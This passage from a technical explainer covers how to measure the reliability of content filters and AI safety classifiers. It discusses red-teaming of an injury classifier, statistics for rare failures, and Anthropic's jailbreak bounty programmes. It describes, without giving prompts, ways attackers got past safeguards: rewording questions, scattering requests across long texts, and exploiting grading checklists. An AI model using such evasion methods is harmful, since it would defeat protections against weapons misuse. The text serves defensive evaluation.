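
The results on length, examples and definitions are less certain than the result on detail, because Feffer and colleagues varied only the level of detail themselves. The other features came with the five original texts, and a set of instructions that contains a definition may differ from the rest in other ways that matter. In addition, the attackers were AI models and their targets were chatbots, not filters. Human attackers might respond differently, particularly if they are paid for each success.

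Definitions are worth including even though the success rate is lower with them, because without one a high count may consist largely of texts that nobody needed to block. The injury project had a very detailed definition, but its instructions still pointed attackers towards borderline cases.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of a red-teaming exercise choose which harms it covers, and that anyone who publishes results should also publish the instructions. For a filter, how contractors are paid matters as much as how the instructions are worded, because a contractor who earns the same for a doubtful miss as for a clear one has no reason to spend longer looking for a clear one.

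### What the team would have changed

The dmz post proposes asking contractors for the most egregious failures they can find and giving them tools designed for this. It suggests that the existing tool probably helps far more with plain failures than with borderline ones, because plain failures require changing many words, which would be very slow by hand. The team did not measure this, or how much each part of the tool contributed.

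The paper also proposes retraining much more often. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using a trick long after discovering it. With small batches and frequent updates, each trick would soon stop working. If the classifier learned to recognise the tool's style, attackers would also have to write texts that looked like ordinary stories. The twenty-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives this proposal some support, since attacks on a frequently updated model produced better training data than attacks on a fixed one.

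The third proposal is to choose a task that only a competent system can fail. The injury filter could fail because it did not understand a sentence, but Redwood was more concerned about a future AI system that understands what people want and does something else. To study that kind of failure, the post suggests counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill.

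This last change would suit Redwood's purpose but not that of someone running a content filter. If a filter passes a threat because its model is too weak to interpret the text, the threat still reaches its target. The operator's test has to keep counting such failures, even if a bigger model might fix them.

The team chose to move on to simpler tasks rather than repeat the experiment with these changes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of checking whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one. A program can check the answer instantly, so researchers can run many rounds without paying anyone to label the results.

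The post says the project's failure is not a clean negative result, because avoidable mistakes could explain it. It concludes that people who make many mistakes should not expect to get a robust filter easily, and that the failure is weak evidence about what a better-run project could achieve. That is reasonable, but the same mistakes also make the positive findings harder to interpret. If the attacks were mostly borderline and stylistically similar, the doubled time to break the filter is little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker looking for plain failures.

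### Whether a larger model would have done better

Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to fail less often but thought their position would be much the same, since even the best models of the time misunderstood many things that people understand. A reader of the dmz post tested the plain failure on GPT-3, which is several hundred times larger than the injury classifier. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly but became much more reliable when told to work through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was unsurprising, because the text had been written to fool a different model. A fair test would attack GPT-3 with the same kind of tool and record how long it took to find a failure.

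The study of automated attacks by Howe and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closer to such a test. Its largest classifiers had about 46 times as many parameters as the injury filter. Size alone did not reliably protect a model, but larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training. This supports the view in the post that a bigger classifier would have made better use of 6,000 attacks. However, attacks still succeeded more often as the attacker used more computing power, even against models that had trained on them.

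Howe and colleagues also tested chatbots of different sizes on harmful requests and found that the larger ones were consistently harder to attack. Unlike the classifiers, these chatbots had already had safety training. The researchers think this explains the difference, because larger models benefit more from such training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models that score text quality, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as the researchers knew, none had undergone adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that insert sentences into the text worked better on larger models. Neither study had people search for plain failures with a tool like Redwood's, so neither shows how long people would take to find one in a much larger injury filter.

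## Measuring failures that almost never happen

The last injury classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in its ordinary test, or 0.08%. Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained no misses, or four. The test gives only a range of plausible miss rates, and that range narrows slowly as the sample grows. If a filter almost never fails, measuring its miss rate precisely can take more snippets than people can label. Testers then turn to attacks, or to methods that estimate low rates from small samples, and these need assumptions that a plain random sample does not.

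### What a clean test proves

If a filter misses a share $m$ of forbidden texts, the chance that $n$ forbidden texts drawn at random produce no miss is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who tries $n$ randomly sampled harmful texts and finds no misses can say with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is at most about $3/n$. At any higher rate, the tester would find no misses less than 5% of the time. Each miss the tester finds raises this bound.

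| Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Forbidden texts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Random texts needed if 2.4% are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 1.25 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 | 3.2 million |

In the ordinary test that Ziegler and colleagues ran, 2.4% of the snippets were injurious. Even if the classifier had missed none of them, they would have needed more than twelve times as many labelled snippets to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, where 1 message in 100,000 is forbidden, showing this would take 3 billion random messages, or everything users send in 300 days.

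A filter is likely to pass such a test only if its miss rate is far below the claimed limit. A filter that misses 1 forbidden text in 20,000 is comfortably within the limit but has only a 22% chance of catching all 30,000 test texts. To have a 90% chance, it could miss only about 1 in 285,000.

The tester also has to fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding texts until the bound looks good, or starts again after an early miss, will overstate how reliable the filter is.

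The bound assumes that the labels are right. The injury test included about 97,600 harmless snippets, and the filter let roughly three quarters of them through. If labellers had wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 of the harmless snippets as injurious, they would have added about ten snippets to the injurious group and perhaps seven false misses. The researchers counted only two misses in total. Labellers can also hide real misses by marking injurious snippets as harmless, and they may well do this with the same subtle texts that the filter gets wrong.

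Researchers can test several filters on one labelled sample. Ziegler told Filan that his team labelled one set of unfiltered snippets and used it to judge all four classifiers, because labelling a separate sample of each classifier's accepted output would have taken four times as many labels.

### Telling two filters apart

The last injury classifier missed two of 2,447 forbidden snippets, and another missed three. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.30% for the last classifier and from about 0.03% to 0.36% for the other. The other classifier's measured rate is 50% higher, but the intervals overlap so much that the test gives almost no reason to prefer either. If the true rates were 0.08% and 0.12%, a tester using a separate sample for each classifier would need about 96,000 forbidden texts per sample for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because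 only 2.4% of random texts are forbidden, the tester would have to label about 4 million random texts for each classifier.

Running both filters on the same texts makes it easier to tell which is better, because only the texts on which they disagree matter. If the filters are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Six disagreements would then all favour the same filter about 3% of the time, and five about 6%. All the misses in the injury test came from four texts, so no two classifiers could have disagreed on even five.

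### Attack sets and time to break

Because very low failure rates are so hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed instead measuring the miss rate on a set of attacks and how hard it is to find a new attack. A fixed attack set is easy to reuse and gives fairly precise numbers. With 400 attacks, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. But that margin accounts only for chance variation among attacks drawn from the same source.

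A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative once developers have trained the filter on them or on similar ones. After that, it is useful mainly for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old failure.

Time to break is the total hours of attack $T$ divided by the number of confirmed misses $B$, and measuring it requires fresh attacks. Its 95% margin of error is roughly $2/\sqrt{B}$ as a share of the estimate, which is about 20% for 100 confirmed misses and about 40% for 25. $T$ has to include the hours spent on failed attempts, because averaging only the successful ones would make the filter look easier to break than it is.

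The margin assumes that finds arrive independently and at a steady rate, but those made by human attackers rarely do. Suppose that someone searches for ten hours, discovers a trick, and uses it twenty times in the next two hours. The time to break is twelve hours divided by twenty finds, or 36 minutes. That figure mostly reflects how quickly the attacker could repeat the trick, while the first ten hours show how long the filter held out. Both numbers are useful, and a tester can report both by grouping the finds by trick.

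In the injury experiment, each contractor attacked a single classifier for a whole day. Ziegler and colleagues note that this let contractors learn tricks specific to that classifier. The researchers also kept the hours spent on each classifier roughly equal, rather than the number of attacks. With equal numbers of attacks, variation in how well each contractor did against each classifier could have distorted the comparison.

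Attackers also differ in skill, so a few of them may find most of the failures. The margin of error then depends more on the number of attackers than on the number of failures found. One way to account for this is to recalculate the result many times with different random selections of attackers and see how much it varies.

If nobody finds a miss, the earlier reasoning applies to hours instead of texts. If attackers find misses at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that they find none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which equals 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. After 300 hours without a miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that these attackers would find at most one miss per 100 hours on average.

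If 5,000 users each spent an hour a month trying to beat the filter, and were exactly as good at it as the testers, the bound would still allow 50 misses a month. More skilled users could find many more, because the bound applies only to the pool the testers came from. The result also depends on how the hours were divided, since three hundred people working for an hour each would probably never find an attack that takes forty hours to develop.

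### Small chances over many attempts

An attacker with a chance $p$ of success on each try succeeds at least once in $k$ independent tries with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance varies between tries, the probability of at least one success is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that try $i$ succeeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

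Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula's answer can be too high or too low. It is too high if an attacker keeps sending the same text, because most classifiers give that text the same score every time, and a thousand tries achieve no more than one. It is also too high if the service suspends the account after a few blocked messages.

Averaging over easy and hard targets has the same effect. Suppose an attacker wants to get ten different forbidden texts past a filter by rewording them at random. One text has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, and the other nine can never get through. The average chance is 0.1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of the texts will get through within a thousand tries. Only the vulnerable one will, so the actual figure is 10%.

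Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a forecast for chatbots. They assumed that the success chances of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If $U_n$ is the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after $n$ tries each, the share left after a larger number $N$ is about

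$$U_N \approx U_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ comes from fitting the curve to the first $n$ tries. With $\alpha=0.4$, if 40% of requests have failed a hundred times, about 16% will still have failed after a thousand. If every request had the same chance, only about 0.01% would be left. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12.04 for a simpler forecast.

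The fitted curve applies only to the requests, attack, chatbot and judge used to produce it. The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found an attack that did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

Learning causes the opposite error. An attacker who sees which rewordings nearly worked has a better chance on the next try, so a formula based on the first few attempts gives too low an answer. The effect is larger if attackers share what they find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation in which people begin harmful projects at random times and someone releases a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a chatbot's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden requests. The safeguards slow every project until the release, after which unfinished projects continue as though there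 were no safeguards. A thousand attackers who had been failing separately can then all succeed in the same week, which a calculation from their individual chances would not predict.

More tries also give whoever judges the results more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes a failure for a success 0.5% of the time, 200 failed tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated unchanged requests to a chatbot. The measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand. This is another reason to have people confirm every claimed miss by a filter.

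### Labelling suspicious texts more often

A filter's own scores can reduce the number of randomly sampled texts a tester needs to label. If forbidden texts that get through usually score just below the threshold, the tester can sample more heavily from that region and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used this method to estimate the share of videos that broke its rules. An estimate accurate to within 20% takes about 100 violating videos, but for the rarer kinds of violation a uniform sample often contained none.

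If a video makes up a share $p(v)$ of the total and the tester picks it with probability $q(v)$, each violation found counts with weight $p(v)/q(v)$:

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v_i)\,\frac{p(v_i)}{q(v_i)}$$

Here $f(v)$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Liu shows that the best $q(v)$ is proportional to $p(v)\sqrt{g}$, where $g$ is the share of violations among videos with the same score as $v$.

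Suppose a text filter passes 10 million messages a day. Of these, 100,000 score just below the threshold, and 1 in 1,000 of them is forbidden. The other 9.9 million score low, and only 1 in a million of them is forbidden. A tester who labels 20,000 messages at random should expect to find 0.2 misses. Under Liu's rule, the tester would label about 4,800 messages from the group near the threshold and 15,200 from the rest, which raises the expected number to nearly five.

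The 15,200 messages labeled from the other 9.9 million will almost certainly include no forbidden ones. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that the group contains fewer than about 2,000 forbidden messages. If the tester does find one, it counts for about 650 messages, compared with about 21 for one found in the suspicious group. That single message would raise the estimate from around a hundred misses a day to around 750.

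The method therefore relies on few forbidden texts having low scores, but attackers try to write forbidden texts that score low. Liu warns that people who break the rules may upload more of the content that the classifier tends to miss. Among other remedies, he suggests using recent data and picking a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, without regard to score. With a 10% share, no violation found can count for more than ten times what it would in a plain random sample. He also found that standard formulas give intervals that are too narrow when a region contains few violations, and that labelling fewer texts there makes this worse. Slow reviews can also bias the results if reviewers start with the highest scores, because the unfinished cases will mostly be low-scoring ones.

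Researchers use the same kind of weighting to estimate how often a language model produces harmful text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sampling from the copy, and weighting the results to estimate the original model's rate. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For their simplest test events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated runs typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

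These estimates can fail in the same way as the YouTube one. If the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does, the estimate will usually leave out those failures, and will jump when one appears. These estimates would suit a filter that screens a model's output, like the one in the injury experiment, better than one that screens people's messages, because nobody can make an altered copy of the users.

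### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it on networks that classify images or predict collisions. The method needs a number $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when the failure happens. With levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ along the way, and $L_0=-\infty$ so that every input counts at the start,

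$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The program starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% closest to failure. The input furthest from failure in that group sets the cutoff. The program copies the group until it has 10,000 inputs again, then makes up to a thousand small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would move the copy back past the cutoff. It then keeps the closest 10% again and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so a failure with a probability of 1 in a million takes about six rounds to reach.

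Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of these properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, usually in about three seconds each. Plain random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples.

The estimate is reliable only if the small changes let the copies spread through all the inputs above each level. If no series of small changes leads to some of the failures, the program may miss them and underestimate the failure rate. The plain failures that researchers later found in the injury classifier, in which unrelated material surrounded an obvious death, might be unreachable in this way.

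Ziegler and colleagues suggested trying splitting on filters like theirs. The filter's score would show how close a forbidden text is to getting through, but an edit that lowers the score may also remove the forbidden content. For example, changing one word can turn an injury into a near miss. Webb and colleagues avoided this problem with images by assuming that tiny pixel changes leave the correct answer the same. With text, people would have to check the edits, and six rounds could involve 60 million of them. The tester would also need a model of how likely each text is in normal use, or the final probability would mean very little.

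Even a correct estimate would cover only failures that arise by chance. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit a situation with an effective adversary, who needs only one failure, however rare it is among random inputs.

### Extrapolating from the worst few

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures that a small test has not yet shown. They worked with chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time. A question that never produced a harmful answer in testing may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. They call this chance $p$ the question's elicitation probability, and convert it to a score,

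$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that covers extreme events such as record floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the worst question's failure probability by a constant factor. If the worst question in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

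The tests used up to 1,000 questions designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances, and the forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Forecasts for the worst question were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's 72%. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but much too rough to certify that a filter misses fewer than 1 text in 10,000.

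The forecasts assume that users will ask the same sort of questions as the test and will not adapt to the model, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which questions were in the sample, and a small sample may miss the most dangerous part of the range.

Applying this method to an ordinary classifier would take a further assumption, because the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text. Each text therefore has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. Testers could use the classifier's score instead, taking the ten lowest-scoring forbidden texts in a sample and estimating how many more texts they would have to sample before one scored below the threshold. That might work for borderline texts, whose scores fall gradually, but it wouldn't predict a disguise that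 makes a plain threat score almost zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) proposes another kind of extrapolation for cases where no search can find a failing input. The method fits a distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. The calculation treats parts of the activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the result if the activity does not follow a bell-shaped distribution.

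### What a test report has to state

Published success rates are often impossible to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that measure different things. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a change in the evaluation procedure alone moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. For a content filter, readers need at least the following:

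- The rule for what counts as forbidden, who applied it, how many people checked each text, and how many cases stayed unclear.
- The version of the filter, its threshold, and its false positive rate on ordinary text at that threshold. A filter that blocks everything never misses.
- For a random sample, where and when the texts came from, the number of forbidden texts and misses, the interval, and any weighting. "No misses in 100,000 messages" means very little if only ten of them were forbidden.
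- For attacks, the number of attackers and their experience, their instructions and pay, the tools and feedback they had, and the total hours, including hours without a find.
- The number of egregious misses and of distinct tricks, as well as the total number of misses.
- Any limit on attempts, with success rates after one try and after several larger numbers of tries.
- Whether the developers had already trained or adjusted the filter on attacks by the same people or with the same tools.

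*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends that researchers publish a record of each attempt. Another team can then recalculate the success rate for fewer tries or a different judge and compare it with their own results, without repeating the attacks.

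## Paid and persistent attackers: what bounty programmes have found

A bounty programme pays attackers for results instead of for their time. A company sets a target, and the people it admits can work on it for as long as they think the prize is worth the effort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has run several bounty programmes to test the filters that screen Claude's conversations. These show how well a filter works against attackers chosen for skill, offered thousands of dollars and given weeks to work.

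### Training a filter from written rules

The filters are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They worried mainly about people without scientific training, who would need correct answers to many questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A trick that works on one question would be of little use to them, so the filters target universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field.

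Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules describe forbidden content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and others describe similar but harmless content, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training generates questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. To limit false alarms, the researchers add ordinary questions that contractors wrote.

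Each text's label follows from the rule it was written to illustrate, so people don't have to label the texts one by one. To cover a new kind of forbidden content, developers add a rule and generate more text. But if the generating model applies a rule wrongly, the filter may learn the same error.

Two filters work together. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears and updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word). If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops there. The training labels apply only to whole answers, so the classifier has to learn to predict from the first $t$ tokens whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

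$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y,p_t)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The first term trains the model to keep predicting the next token, which stabilises the training. The prediction itself is a mixture,

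$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$ and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the filter works in use, because one high score is enough to stop the answer for good.

The researchers had also tried fine-tuning the chatbot itself to resist attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, this resistance did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to separate filters.

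### The first bounty

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, says the programme lasted two months. It ran on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of the roughly 800 people who applied, choosing them mostly by having an older Claude model score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Most had tried to jailbreak chatbots before, and some hunted bounties full time. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

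Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. To earn the full $15,000, they had to find one method that made the guarded chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer all ten. A method that worked on fewer questions earned less. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key points from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could see which answers had passed and try once more.

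Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the work, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody timed the work directly, so the researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of equal length and counted the blocks in which each person was active. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. If participants overstated their hours in the survey, the true figure is lower.

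Anthropic received 113 reports and analysed 85, after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

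By the $3/T$ rule in the previous section, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak means these attackers would probably find at most one per 1,570 hours. With the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the limit is one per 1,080 hours. A different set of ten questions might also have changed the result, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail but only four answered the hardest.

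One report seemed to contain answers to every question. The output classifier had worked, but a programming error in the software around it let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A tester who checked only the classifier's verdicts would have missed the error.

In the best of the other reports, participants mostly exploited the checklist. Some reworded a question until it was almost innocent, and others got answers so long that they touched on many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest. Similarly, the contractors in the injury experiment had drifted towards borderline texts because the rules rewarded such texts. The payment rule could also have hidden worse failures, since participants earned nothing extra for an answer with more than half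 the detail.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a tenth of the attackers' queries against different versions of the system. An unguarded model gave a passing answer only 16% of the time, because so many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters. The chatbot's ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. An unguarded model is easier to misuse than the 16% suggests, because anyone facing one could ask the question plainly.

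Sharma and colleagues defend counting only universal jailbreaks with a simple model of a project that takes $N$ steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at every step is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. (Their full model also gives some credit for partial answers.) They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, a method that works on one question probably works on similar ones, and attackers can try again.

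The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with the criterion, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. His objection is decisive for most content filters, because a threat or a grooming message does harm as soon as it arrives, whether or not the same disguise would work on other messages. If a jailbreak that works on even one question counts as a failure, the prototype failed many times.

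### A usable version, tested by machine

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use. At the thresholds used in the bounty, it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. That is more than the quarter of harmless text that the injury filter rejected.

The team then built a more practical version. They wrote many more rules for harmless content, reset the thresholds, varied the training texts more and based the classifiers on a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), too small a difference to be statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. False refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so they probably affected students and chemists most.

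This version was tested automatically rather than by people. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the chatbot alone and 4.4% against the guarded one. Some of the prompts used kinds of attack absent from the training data. Larger classifiers were consistently more robust in these tests, whereas in Howe and colleagues' study of automated attacks, size alone did not reliably improve robustness.

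No filter in the paper by Sharma and colleagues both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and refused only 0.38% more conversations. The prototype withstood the attacks, and a later version had the low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's subject matter. The resulting filter refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on the replayed attacks, but the attackers had written those attacks for a different filter.

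### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question related to chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed people whether they had passed. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and estimated the total effort at 3,700 hours. Two days after the start, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

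Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the contest. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed in parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but no single method of theirs met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

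If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have produced no complete successes. The later successes may have come from persistence, the prizes or the chance to learn from others, and the demonstration's results are not enough to separate these causes.

The demonstration's result is compatible with the earlier bounty's, since attackers could easily find no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours and one in 3,700 even if the two filters were equally strong. The demonstration is better evidence about ordinary use if its filter was closer to the usable version than to the prototype, but Anthropic's post does not give that filter's refusal rate.

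### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed a structural weakness in using two separate filters. The output classifier could not see the user's question, so attackers could get answers that looked harmless on their own. Attackers also got past the input classifier by scattering a request across a longer text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that such disguises often made the chatbot less competent. On difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. The difference between the disguises worried them because it suggested that attackers could find others that did even less damage to the answers.

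Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. This cost about 50% more to run than the two separate filters. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only suspicious conversations. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms, because the conversations it flags go to the exchange classifier instead of being refused immediately.

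The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chatbot calculates anyway while writing its answer. If $h_t$ is the list of these numbers at token $t$, the probe computes

$$z_t=w\cdot h_t+b$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ learned from labelled conversations. Averaging $z_t$ over neighbouring tokens prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score for those conversations was 55% probe and 45% classifier. The combination worked well partly because the two tended to make different mistakes.

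Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in bounty programmes with eight questions each. As before, an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Cost relative to the first row |
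|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took the person who found it 30 hours. No attack on that system got passing answers to all eight questions. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers did, as did one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier.

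The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Per query, attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities nearly four times as often in the first system as in the last, but that comparison rests on 14 vulnerabilities across both systems. If the two had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the last system, because it received fewer queries. This calculation also treats every query as an independent try, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

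Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Most of that fall came before the new design, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the filter scored real traffic alongside the live system. It is the share of all traffic that was flagged, so it may include some attacks that the filter correctly flagged.

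No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme found several for the same filter, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the strongest warning against treating a bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak as proof that none exists.

### Why the programmes are not like for like

| | First bounty | Public demonstration | Final 2026 system |
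|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded chatbot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Help for attackers | Results after each report, then one retry | Instant grading | Practice questions with their checklists |
| Complete sets of answers | None | Four, one by a universal jailbreak | None |
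| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | Not given | 0.05% |

The prototype withstood nearly three times as many hours of attack as the 2026 system, so these results do not show that the newer system is as strong while refusing almost nobody. By the $3/T$ rule, the 2026 system's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only a rate above about one per 580 hours. However, the 2026 attackers had fewer questions to answer, more money to gain and better practice material, all of which should have made a complete success more likely. They also faced a different chatbot and different questions, which could have made success easier or harder.

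The rules also changed between the second and third systems in the 2026 work. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. It also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. These changes fixed a fault in the first bounty, which gave participants no reason to seek answers with more than half of the unguarded model's detail.

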